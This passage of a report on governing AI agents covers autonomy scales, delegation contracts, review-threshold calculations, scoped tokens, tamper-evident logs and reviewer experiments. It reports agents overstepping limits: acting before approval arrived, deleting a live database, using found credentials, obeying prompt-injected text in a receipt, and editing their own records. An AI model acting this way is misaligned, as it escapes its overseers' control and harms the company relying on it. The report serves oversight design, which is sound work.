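None of this has been tested in a trial, and much of the paper concerns open markets in which agents bid for work, which a project team rarely needs. Current practice seems less systematic. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that the autonomy they reported giving varied much more between developers than between activities. Ulloa and colleagues found that Microsoft's product managers considered accountability when they delegated, but also whether a task felt like part of their professional identity and whether their team would disapprove of using AI for it. The last two considerations are reasonable, but they are a poor basis for setting an agent's spending limit. Without a written rule, an expense agent's freedom may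 depend mainly on which manager supervises it.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The better-known levels of driving automation are based on that earlier work. For AI agents, the framework adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which ranks agents by the role left to the user.

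Assalaarachchi and colleagues adapted that scale to the AI "junior project manager" described earlier. They propose four working modes, which the human project manager would choose for each task according to its complexity and risk:

| User's role in Feng's scale | What the user can do | Matching mode for a project agent | Suggested tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | AI-assisted | Project planning, negotiating, mentoring |
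| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work, edits the plan and can take over at any time | Human-AI collaborative | Planning the next stage, estimating effort |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over | Supervised-AI | Reports and emails |
| 4. Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Guided AI-autonomy | Meeting notes, reminders |
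| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | None | None |

Assalaarachchi and colleagues left out the fifth level so that the human project manager would remain accountable in every mode and could stop the agent at any time.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. This distinction is useful for a company because a single level can't describe both how often an agent must consult its user and how much damage it can do.

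Level numbers are easy to misread. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. In a scale based on the agent's role, level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Feng's scale has the same two words in the opposite order because they describe the user's role. A contract for a "level 3 agent" should therefore name the scale. Wu and colleagues first tried Feng's roles in their questionnaire, but replaced them with a simple five-point scale because pilot participants found them difficult and slow to interpret.

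The approver level deserves the most suspicion, since the user's formal authority can hide a lack of real authority. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level, and note that an agent that needs one easy approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the exact figure matters less than the pattern.

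Feng and colleagues propose checking an agent's level by running it on a test without help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a set score. An agent that succeeds alone would count as level 5. This fits awkwardly with their main argument that the level should reflect how much human involvement the designers require, because the test measures how much the agent needs. They also suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate. This seems right, since connecting a harmless agent to the payment system can make it risky.

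Both scales are proposals, and neither team tested whether using its levels prevents mistakes. Assalaarachchi and colleagues describe theirs as a preliminary vision without empirical evidence. It builds on an earlier review by Assalaarachchi, Masood and colleagues, *Generative AI for Software Project Management*, which covered 47 blogs, articles and industry reports. That review shows what practitioners were discussing, but not whether these modes work. The team planned to survey practitioners next but does not appear to have published any results.

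One of their examples suggests that complexity and risk are not enough to choose a mode. They put meeting notes in the freest mode because the task is simple and seems low-risk. But they also cite an incident in which the transcription service Otter.ai sent a confidential conversation to unintended recipients after a Zoom meeting, and business deals collapsed. An agent should have separate limits for taking notes and sending them, because only taking them is easy to reverse.

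### Delegation contracts

A level describes an agent in general, and a company also needs to specify what the agent may do in a particular job. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes writing this down in a delegation contract. It is an internal record, not a legal agreement. It names an accountable manager and sets out the agent's purpose, permissions, required evidence and escalation rules, and the events that trigger a new review. It also assigns the agent to one of three tiers:

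| Tier | What the agent does | Example for expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advisory | Drafts or recommends, and a person acts | Recommends approving the hotel claim |
| 2. Conditional automation | Carries out narrow actions if specified checks pass | Approves the claim only if the receipt and booking record agree |
| 3. Delegated execution | Completes a class of routine work without prior approval, within limits | Approves and closes all routine taxi claims under a set amount |

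The second tier has no clear equivalent in Feng's scale, because it replaces a person's approval with a check on the evidence. This tier would have helped with the cancelled hotel stay. If the contract had required a current booking record, the agent would have found the cancellation or, without access to the record, passed the claim to a person.

Holmström's example is an agent that handles customers' billing questions. At the second tier, it may send a standard reply about an invoice only if it finds the invoice, the account status, an approved policy article and a matching ledger entry. It must escalate if records contradict each other, if the customer mentions hardship or fraud, or if the same complaint keeps returning. It may never waive a fee. The contract must be recertified after a new model, prompt, data source or billing policy, after an incident, or when staff begin to override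 the agent more often.

The manager responsible for the workflow would own the contract. Technical staff would check the agent's capability, and legal, risk or security staff would review the limits. A senior business owner would approve the tier before the agent could write to records or contact outsiders. This is a lot of paperwork for an agent that summarises meetings, but Holmström would exempt casual uses in which a person substantially reviews the result. A contract would be required when an agent's output can become the company's action without much human rework.

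The case for such a specific document is that AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks much the same, a pattern called the "jagged frontier". Holmström takes this idea from a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which GPT-4 improved consultants' speed and quality on some tasks but made them less accurate on another. GPT-4 is now an old model and the frontier has certainly moved, but it is still uneven. In CoworkerBench, much newer agents still did far worse on checks that depended on other people.

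Authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. Holmström describes an agent that drafts replies, to which someone later adds a one-click send button. The employee still has formal authority over each message, but accepting it is easiest. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, similarly warns against authority that arises from default settings or broad consent, and argues that users must be able to revoke it. Both papers are conceptual, and no study has yet compared companies with and without delegation contracts. A contract would probably do little if nobody read it after signing.

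### Where should the approval limit be?

Holmström's template has a space for a financial limit but no method for choosing one. A simple calculation gives a starting point. For each claim, let:

- p be the chance that the agent wrongly approves it;
- d be the chance that a reviewer catches the error;
- L be the loss if nobody does;
- c be the cost of the review.

A review saves p × d × L on average, so it pays when:

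p × d × L > c

As an illustration, suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer catches half of its errors, and six minutes of a clerk's time costs $4. If a wrong approval loses the whole amount, review pays when:

L > $4 / (0.02 × 0.5) = $400

The $480 hotel claim is just worth reviewing, because the expected saving is $4.80. The company's limit of $500 is therefore slightly too high on these figures, although it would be right if the reviewer caught only 40% of errors. The result is sensitive to both probabilities:

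| Agent's error rate (p) | Reviewer's catch rate (d) | Review claims above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | $400 |
| 2% | 25% | $800 |
| 1% | 50% | $800 |
| 5% | 50% | $160 |

If the agent is wrong on 1% of taxi receipts and 5% of foreign hotel bills, the two types of claim should have different limits. The reviewers' catch rate is the hardest figure to measure because a company has to plant errors to do so. When reviewers get worse, the calculation leads to less review and more freedom for the agent. That is correct if nothing else can change, but the company might do better to give its reviewers fewer claims and more time for each.

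The rule can fail badly when errors repeat. Suppose the company stops paying for lunches on home-working days, and the agent misreads the new policy and keeps approving them. Each claim is for $60, so a review would save an average of $0.60 and cost $4. The rule therefore recommends reviewing none of them. After 500 claims, the company has lost:

500 × $60 = $30,000

The 2% error rate is for all claims combined. The rate for this type of claim is now 100%, and nobody knows it. Separate clerks might also misread the policy, but they would be less likely to all misread it the same way.

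The company therefore needs a cumulative cap as well as a limit per claim. It could make the agent stop after approving $3,000 of any one type of expense, until a clerk has checked five of those claims. If all five are wrong and the clerk has a 50% chance of noticing each error, the chance of noticing at least one is:

1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

The check costs $20 and would probably stop the loss at $3,000. Ten such checks over 500 claims would cost $200, whereas reviewing every claim would cost $2,000. The 97% holds only if each look is independent, and a clerk who has misread the policy in the same way as the agent will miss all five errors.

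A cap for each employee would also help, because people who learn that nobody reviews claims under $400 may start submitting claims for $390 or splitting a $900 bill into three. Random checks below the limit would make this riskier.

For the schedule agent, L usually has to be estimated. If a wrong site instruction costs $50,000, the agent gets one in 200 instructions wrong, and a reviewer catches half of these mistakes, each review saves $125 on average. That easily justifies a few minutes of the project manager's time. However, c should also include the cost of any delay. A crew that stands idle for an hour while she is in a meeting could cost more than the review saves, so she should approve such instructions the day before.

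### A grant of authority for the schedule agent

The following grant, also an illustration, uses most of the headings in Holmström's template, with limits for the payroll project. "Spare time" means the number of days a task can slip without delaying the go-live date or any other task.

| Term | Schedule agent, payroll replacement project |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare finished work with the approved plan, report delays and suggest remedies |
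| Agent owner | Head of the project office |
| Who approves proposals | The project manager, or her named deputy |
| May do alone | Read the schedule and task comments; warn the project manager when the index is 0.95 or lower, or when a task with no spare time is a day late; remind team members of due dates; move a task by up to three working days within its spare time |
| Cumulative limit | Ten moves a week, and no second move of the same task without approval |
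| May only propose | Reassigning people; moving a task that has no spare time; asking another department for someone's time; giving any instruction to a contractor |
| Must never | Change the baseline or anyone's estimate of finished work; commit money; assign work by people's past speed; approve its own proposals; pass its authority to another agent; change its own permissions |
| Evidence before acting | The task's current record and a named source for the cause of the delay; for any site, the full address as well as the code |
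| Must stop and escalate | When records conflict, a team member objects, or a request falls outside this grant |
| If nobody replies | Take no action, and remind the approver and then the deputy |
| Record of each change | The old date, the new date, the reason and the evidence |
| Who can suspend it | The project manager or the agent owner, immediately |
| Review | Every month, and after an incident or any change of model, instructions, tools or data sources |
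| Expiry | The day the project closes |
| Signatures | Agent owner, project sponsor, technical reviewer, risk reviewer |

The agent can change the schedule alone only by moving a task within its spare time. The stakes are low, the project manager can check the move in seconds, and she can reverse it until someone has rearranged their week around the new date. The weekly limit guards against a repeated mistake, such as treating a public holiday as a working day.

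The head of the project office owns the agent because that post will still exist after the project. The project manager approves proposals because she knows the work. She can also suspend the agent herself, since she would otherwise be accountable for a schedule she could not protect.

Contractor instructions need approval because of the warehouse example, and the company's contract with the contractor should contain the same rule. The ban on assigning work by people's past speed avoids a use that European law would probably treat as high-risk. The rule about silence exists because agents in CoworkerBench sometimes asked for approval and then acted without waiting for it.

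If the agent does well, the project manager may want to let it reassign people on its own. She should ask for a longer record than seems necessary. Even if 1% of its proposals were bad, the agent would have a 37% chance of making 100 good ones in a row, and about a 5% chance of making 300. The payroll project might produce only 40 reassignments, so most of the evidence would have to come from similar projects. Her approvals are weak evidence, because she may have approved some bad proposals when she was busy. She would need to check how the reassignments turned out.

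## How does software enforce those limits and record who authorised what?

The grant above forbids the schedule agent to change the baseline. The company could write that rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. It would be much safer to give the agent an account without permission to edit the baseline, so that the scheduling software rejects any attempt. However, software can't enforce every term of a grant this way.

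### Instructions and permissions

A model reads its instructions as text, along with the emails, receipts and comments it comes across while working. It usually follows its instructions, but it may misread an ambiguous rule or give more weight to a later message that conflicts with it. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document the agent will read, which is known as prompt injection. Ordinary code in the receiving system enforces permissions by comparing each request with a list of what the account may do, so the same request gets the same answer however the model interpreted its instructions. Replit's agent could delete a live database because no such check enforced the ban on changes.

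South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, conclude that rules in plain language are too unreliable to use alone, since a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They separate limits on resources, such as files and databases, from limits on tasks. Permissions work well for resources because a company can list them. They work less well for an open-ended task such as "approve reasonable claims". For the schedule agent, the division might look like this:

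| Term in the grant | What software can enforce | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Never change the baseline | The account can't edit it | Nothing |
| No more than ten moves a week | The scheduling system counts them and rejects the eleventh | Which moves to make |
| Give a named source for the cause of a delay | The system rejects a move if the field is empty | Whether the source supports the explanation |
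| Escalate when a team member objects | Very little | Recognising an objection |

Writing permissions is slow, so South and colleagues suggest letting a language model translate a plain request into formal rules that a person then reviews. They warn that reviewers may miss subtle errors. For example, a finance manager might write "approve routine travel up to $500 a trip" and get a rule that allows $500 per claim. An employee who submits four claims for one trip could then receive $2,000 without anyone checking.

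The limits on an agent's own account also do little to restrain it if it can find credentials for a more powerful account, as the agent at PocketOS did. *Back to the Future*, an article from the US standards agency NIST, advises companies to manage credentials properly across the whole organisation, because agents may find forgotten ones while looking for a way to finish a task.

### One expense payment, step by step

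Suppose the engineer on the payroll project claims $640 for a two-night hotel stay. The expense agent may approve claims under $500 alone, so this one needs the project manager's approval. In a well-designed system, the claim would go through these steps:

1. The agent signs in under its own identity, using a cryptographic key that the company issued to it. A register lists the finance manager as its owner.
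2. The company's identity server gives the agent a token, a small signed digital record. The token names the finance manager as the person the agent acts for and covers only this claim.
3. The agent opens the claim, the receipt, the travel policy and the hotel booking. It can't see salaries or edit bank details, because the token follows the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access a job requires.
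4. The agent finds that the receipt, booking and policy agree, and recommends approval. Separate software compares $640 with the $500 limit and sends the claim to the project manager.
5. The expense system holds the claim at an approval gate until the project manager approves it under her own login. The agent's account can't create an approval. Hers covers this amount, receipt and bank account, and lapses if any of them changes.
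6. The payment system confirms the approval, checks that nobody has already paid this claim number, and sends the money.
7. Each system records what it received, what it did and on whose authority, in a log that the agent can't edit.

The model decides only whether the documents agree. If it gets that wrong, the project manager can still stop any payment that needs her approval. A $480 claim doesn't need it, so the other steps would pay the claim despite the error. The software enforces the approval limit but can't assess whether it was set sensibly.

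Least privilege matters most for powers that nobody expects the agent to use. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose team, short of time, gave it an existing account with broad permissions. The agent places orders outside company policy. It also changes suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approves the changes automatically. The agent needed permission to place orders but not to edit bank details.

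The spending check belongs outside the model for the same reason. South and colleagues use the example of an agent buying a flight. The user could put a card number and a budget in the prompt, but it is safer for the booking service to store the card and enforce the limit. Because the payment system checks the claim number, an agent that gets an unclear reply can also resend the request without paying twice.

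A gate in software also stops an agent from acting before the answer arrives, as some agents did in CoworkerBench. The company still has to decide what triggers the gate. South and colleagues suggest listing allowed and forbidden actions and asking a person about anything on neither list. NIST mentions "flight plans", sets of actions that a person approves in advance, as one way to reduce questions. A flight plan would suit the schedule agent's Monday routine of reading the board, updating the index and sending reminders. It would be a poor way to approve contractor instructions, because the project manager needs to see each address.

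### What a delegated credential contains

Delegated credentials usually build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to an account in another without sharing a password. For example, a traveller can let an online calendar read an itinerary from an airline. South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming who someone is, so that they also cover agents. Their design has three tokens:

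- The user ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's abilities, limitations and connections to other systems.
- The delegation token refers to both of the others and states what the agent may do for the person, who signs it.

For the hotel claim, the delegation token might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
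|---|---|
| Person delegating | Finance manager, with a reference to her user ID token |
| Agent | Expense agent, with a reference to its agent ID token |
| Purpose | Check one travel claim |
| Permissions | Read the claim, receipt, policy and booking; record a recommendation; approve if under $500 |
| Where it is valid | The expense and booking systems only |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue |
| Revocation | An address where systems can check whether she has cancelled it |
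| Logging | An address to which systems report what the agent did |
| Signature | A code computed from all the fields above with the finance manager's private key |

The signature lets any system that trusts the company's identity server confirm that the finance manager granted these permissions and that nobody has altered them since. If someone changed $500 to $5,000, the signature would no longer match.

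Outsiders could also benefit. In the earlier example of apparent authority, a contractor trusted a $12,000 instruction because it couldn't see the agent's $5,000 limit. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances. The contractor's ordering system could read the limit in the token and reject the instruction. This works only if the contractor has software that checks tokens, and a small firm that takes instructions by email probably doesn't.

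South and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have to authorise an agent separately for each service, and that the identity provider can see which services the agent uses. They propose a design but do not measure whether it prevents mistakes.

OAuth is poorly suited to agents unless it is modified, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents. It assumes that a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from one application to one service. Companies that use it unchanged for agents tend to let the agent reuse the person's own token, or give it a permanent key with overly broad access. Both practices make it harder to establish who did what.

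### How authority narrows when an agent passes it on

The expense agent might use a second agent that only reads receipts. It should not hand over its own token, because the receipt reader has no need to approve anything. It should get a narrower one:

| Holder | Permissions | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Read all claims; approve those under $500 | As long as she holds the post |
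| Expense agent | Check this claim; approve it if under $500 | 15 minutes |
| Receipt reader | Read this claim's receipt | 1 minute |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to OpenID Connect, would make this narrowing compulsory. No one could pass on more permission than they hold, and systems would have to validate the whole chain of delegations. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets companies cap the chain's length.

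Narrowing an agent's permissions limits the damage from a bad instruction. If a forged receipt contains hidden text telling the receipt reader to approve the claim, the reader has no permission to do so. It could still report a false total to the expense agent, which should therefore compare the total with the booking.

Permissions are harder to narrow when agents communicate in ordinary language. South and colleagues describe a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data and explains in plain English what the user has allowed. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of that permission, such as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one year's transactions. The user or the project management agent approves that version, and the system logs it. Approval by the user is preferable because the project management agent might have misunderstood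 the original request.

*AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every system along a chain of agents trace authority back to the person who first granted it. NIST points to a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is intended to carry this information from one step to the next. The problem should be easier to solve inside a single company, where one identity server can issue every token, than between a company and its contractors.

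### Expiry and revocation

A permanent key is dangerous because anyone who obtains it can use it. NIST notes that companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use one. Tying the token to a cryptographic key held by the agent makes a stolen copy useless without that key. *AI Identity* also describes vaults that keep the real credential and give the agent only a reference to it. The company can then cut off the agent by cancelling the reference.

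Expiry alone is too slow to stop an agent that is doing damage. Some systems check a token's signature but don't ask whether anyone has revoked it, so a cancelled token continues to work until it expires. At 400 actions a second, roughly the speed alleged in the case of the 48,000 deleted files, an agent could do a lot in 15 minutes:

400 × 900 seconds = 360,000 actions

Systems should therefore check for revocation at every payment or deletion. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) similarly recommends short-lived identities that systems verify at each critical operation. Revocation does not undo what the agent has already done, so the finance manager would still have to recover any money that had left the account.

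NIST has been working on guidance for this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, including how to issue, verify and revoke them.

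Many of the questions in the February paper are still difficult, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. A schedule agent might need the purchasing records only once, to explain a late delivery. Permanent access would be excessive, but refusing access would leave the delay unexplained. A temporary token for that one search seems the best compromise, but someone has to approve it. The proposed project also starts with agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't immediately help a contractor who receives instructions from another company's agent.

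### When two agents are not two checks

Segregation of duties is easy to write into software. The payment system can reject any claim that the same account both prepared and approved. With agents, it should also check whether the two accounts act on the same person's authority. Otherwise, a finance manager could delegate authority to one agent that prepares payments and another that approves them, and the log would show two separate identities.

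Two agents with different owners may still fail together if they run on the same model. Suppose the expense agent wrongly passes 2% of claims, and a second agent would also get 2% wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 4 claims in 10,000

If they always made mistakes on the same claims, both would be wrong on 200 in 10,000, and the second agent would add nothing. The true figure is probably in between. Two copies of a model have the same training, and a company may well give them the same policy document. If one misreads "04/05" on a British receipt as 5 April, the other probably will too.

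The evidence for this is indirect, including DeBardeleben's example of the AI judge that shared a saboteur's objection. Using a different model may not be enough either, since all five models that reviewed the unauthorised advertising offer in CoworkerBench approved it. Neither result shows how often two agents would pass the same bad hotel claim. A company would have to measure that by planting false claims and counting how many get past both agents.

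A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence or a different method from the first. For instance, a fixed rule could compare the claim with the hotel's record of refunds. A second agent should at least open the original receipt, because if it reads only the first agent's summary, it will repeat any error in that summary.

### Agents that borrow a login

All of these controls fail if the agent signs in as a person. Suppose an expense clerk goes on holiday and gives an agent her password so that claims don't pile up. The log then records that she approved 212 claims in a week when she was away. If one was fraudulent, she may take the blame for a decision she never saw. She could also blame the agent for a bad approval of her own from the week before, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise. If the agent prepares claims under its own account and approves them under hers,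 the payment system treats it as two separate parties.

NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. This can make it unclear whether the person or the agent took an action. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account creates the same problem, even if nobody has shared a password. Excessive permissions also make bad payments harder to spot. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from several cybersecurity agencies, describes compromised agents that could approve payments while their actions appeared legitimate in the logs. The guidance recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges.

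Many companies seem to be some way from this. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports figures that the Cloud Security Alliance collected from several surveys:

| Finding | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Use shared service accounts for agents | 43% |
| Let agents operate under a person's identity | 31% |
| Say agents sometimes or often inherit access meant for people or other systems | 52% |
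| Can't reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs | 68% |

These figures are weak evidence. Vendors sponsored the surveys, and companies that sell identity software benefit when the problem looks large. The survey methods also differed, and the Alliance describes its note as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. The first two groups may overlap, so one cannot subtract them from 100% to find how many organisations give each agent its own identity. The figures also do not show how many agents have a named owner.

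Stojan also cites a February survey by the security company Arkose Labs, in which only 26% of 300 enterprise leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Some of that 26% may be wrong, since the survey measured only their confidence. Still, both this figure and the 68% are what one would expect if agents often share accounts.

### What a log must hold, and what it can't show

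An audit trail should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct a decision. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, calls for records of who acted, the terms of the delegation and the context of the transaction, with a clear separation between what a person intended and what the agent did. For the $640 hotel claim, the log would need at least the following:

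| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The agent's identity, model version and instructions | The company may have changed them since |
| The delegation token and the person behind it | To see whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| The original request, in the person's own words | To separate a bad request from bad work |
| The receipt, booking and policy as the agent received them | The booking or policy may have changed later |
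| Every action and reply, including refused requests | To find the step where the error began |
| The project manager's approval, its time and what her screen displayed | To see what she could have known |
| The payment number and any reversal | To trace the money |

The log should include refused requests, which are easy to leave out because they change nothing. If the schedule agent tries to edit the baseline nine times in one week, its owner should know, even though the software stopped it each time.

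The agent must not be able to alter these records. Jai Dargan, whose company sells identity software, tells Stojan that only an append-only record outside the agent's reach would survive an agent that edits its own tracks. A common technique is to give each entry a digital fingerprint, computed from its contents and from the previous entry's fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry 50 = H(contents of entry 50, fingerprint of entry 49)

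H is a function for which it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same result. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A person with full control of the log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should regularly store the latest one somewhere else. The technique exposes changes to old entries, but it can't detect an entry that was false when first written. Booth and colleagues still list tamper-proof logging of agents' actions and intent among their open questions.

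Even a complete log can't establish why a model acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can save it, but Mirsky and colleagues point out that this reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer. If the agent approved a cancelled stay, the log can prove that the agent had opened the booking record containing the cancellation, but not whether the model missed that line or gave it too little weight.

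The auditor can learn more by running the same claim through the same version of the agent 20 times with the cancellation in the record and 20 times without it. If the agent approves the claim about equally often in both cases, the cancellation probably has little effect on its decision. This is good evidence to use in fixing the agent, but it doesn't settle what happened on the original run. The test is possible only if the company kept the old instructions and the vendor still offers the old model.

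The log's record of human approvals has a similar limit. It can record that the project manager approved the $640 claim four seconds after it appeared on her screen, but not whether she looked at the receipt.

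## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Requiring human approval protects a company only if the reviewer notices bad requests. In recent experiments, reviewers caught about 14% to 60% of the errors or unauthorised actions that researchers showed them. Their success seems to depend on what they are checking and how many requests they have already handled. It may also depend on whether the company calls its agent a tool or an employee.

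### One set of errors, three labels

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that name in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Emma Wiles works at Boston University, and her co-authors work at a research institute run by BCG. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

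About a week later, in January 2026, 857 of them returned for an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers told each manager that the drafts came from one of three sources: an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee named ALEX-3 who reported to the manager, or a human employee named Alex who did. The drafts were the same in every group. The researchers excluded 44 people who failed an attention check, which left 813.

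The main measure was an accuracy score, F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. It combines two shares:

- Precision is the share of flagged passages that really contain an error.
- Recall is the share of all errors that the manager flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of them correctly. Her precision is 8/12, or 0.67, her recall is 8/20, or 0.40, and her F1 is 0.50. Flagging every line would give her perfect recall but very low precision, so her F1 would be low.

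On average, the label made no detectable difference. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work scored 0.48, and the AI employee label changed that by only −0.003. But managers whose companies already listed agents on their charts did respond to it:

| Managers at companies with agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | −16% |
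| Asked for a further review when this could cost them | 50% | 72% | +44% |
| Accountability they assigned to themselves, out of 100 points | 51 | 42 | −9 points |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI system | 19 | 27 | +8 points |

The second row needs some explanation. Nearly all managers wanted another review when they risked nothing by asking. This revealed little about their judgement, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested another reviewer gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if she had caught more than half. A manager who made no request kept her tickets.

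Most requests for more review were probably sensible, because the average manager found only about 41% of the errors and so usually did better by asking for help. At companies with agents on their charts, the AI employee label also made managers' requests match their performance better. Wiles may still be partly right that managers who asked for more review were "just kind of kicking it down the road", as she told Dunham. A company would prefer the first reviewer to find the errors, because each further review takes another manager's time.

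The shift in accountability fits how some managers talk about their agents. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes a company with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI can lead others to hold the employee mainly responsible. A manager could then feel less accountable for the agent's work while her colleagues hold her more accountable, which would put her in a moral crumple zone without her noticing.

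### How strong is the subgroup result?

Wiles and colleagues don't give the number of managers in the subgroup. If it made up 23% of the 813, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. Their graphs show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the customary 95%. The published standard errors allow a comparison of the two. The figures below show how much more the AI employee label affected managers at companies with agents on their charts than it affected other managers:

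| Outcome | Estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | −0.084 | −0.148 to −0.020 | −0.160 to −0.008 |
| Requests for further review | +25 points | +11 to +39 | +8 to +42 |
| Accountability assigned to self | −9.8 points | −18.5 to −1.2 | −20.1 to +0.4 |

The rise in requests for review looks fairly reliable. The drop in accuracy could be large or close to zero, and the shift in accountability does not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers examined more than a dozen outcomes, so one or two may look significant by chance.

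Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment before it began. The public part of the registration lists error detection and escalation among the outcomes, but it doesn't mention organisation charts. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers predicted this subgroup result or found it after seeing no average effect.

Companies also chose whether to put agents on their charts, and those that did were larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry produced the same pattern, and none did. Their comparison with the human label adds less than it seems to, because it assumes that the label has the same effect at both kinds of company and so reproduces the estimates in the table above.

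The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. The finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. People may check a new tool more carefully than a familiar colleague, whatever the company calls them. This could account for part of the effect, but it would not explain why only some managers reacted.

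These figures all come from the March 2026 draft. Dunham reports that a July version, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", has the same 16% drop. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises an article by members of the team, which instead gives 18% fewer errors found. The 18% may be based on recall alone, which fell by about 19% in the March draft.

The label effect is not yet established, but it is plausible enough for a company to test on its own managers. The low overall catch rate is better supported because it doesn't depend on a subgroup. Managers reviewing an "AI tool" missed nearly 60% of the errors, and about 30% of what they flagged was not an error. At a 41% catch rate, the $400 threshold calculated earlier for reviewing expense claims would rise to about $490. Twenty minutes is not long to review five documents, but a project manager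 with a queue of approvals may have less.

### When it pays a worker not to check

Careless review looks like a failure of attention. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show mathematically that it can also be a rational choice. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, pass on an AI system's output unchecked, or check the output and redo whatever is wrong. The chance of a correct result is:

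(1 − d) × w + d × a + d × (1 − a) × f × w

Here d is the chance that the worker delegates the task, w is the worker's own success rate, a is the AI's success rate, and f is the chance that the worker detects an AI error. More effort raises f, but each extra minute of checking raises it less than the one before.

The worker and the company weigh the outcomes differently. The company gains more from success and loses more from failure, and it bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the company, while a failure costs them 6 and 12. The company bears 30% of the cost of effort. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 in effort, the payoffs are:

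| | By hand | AI output, unchecked | AI output, checked by a strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% | 83% |
| Worker's payoff | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Company's payoff | 6.75 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

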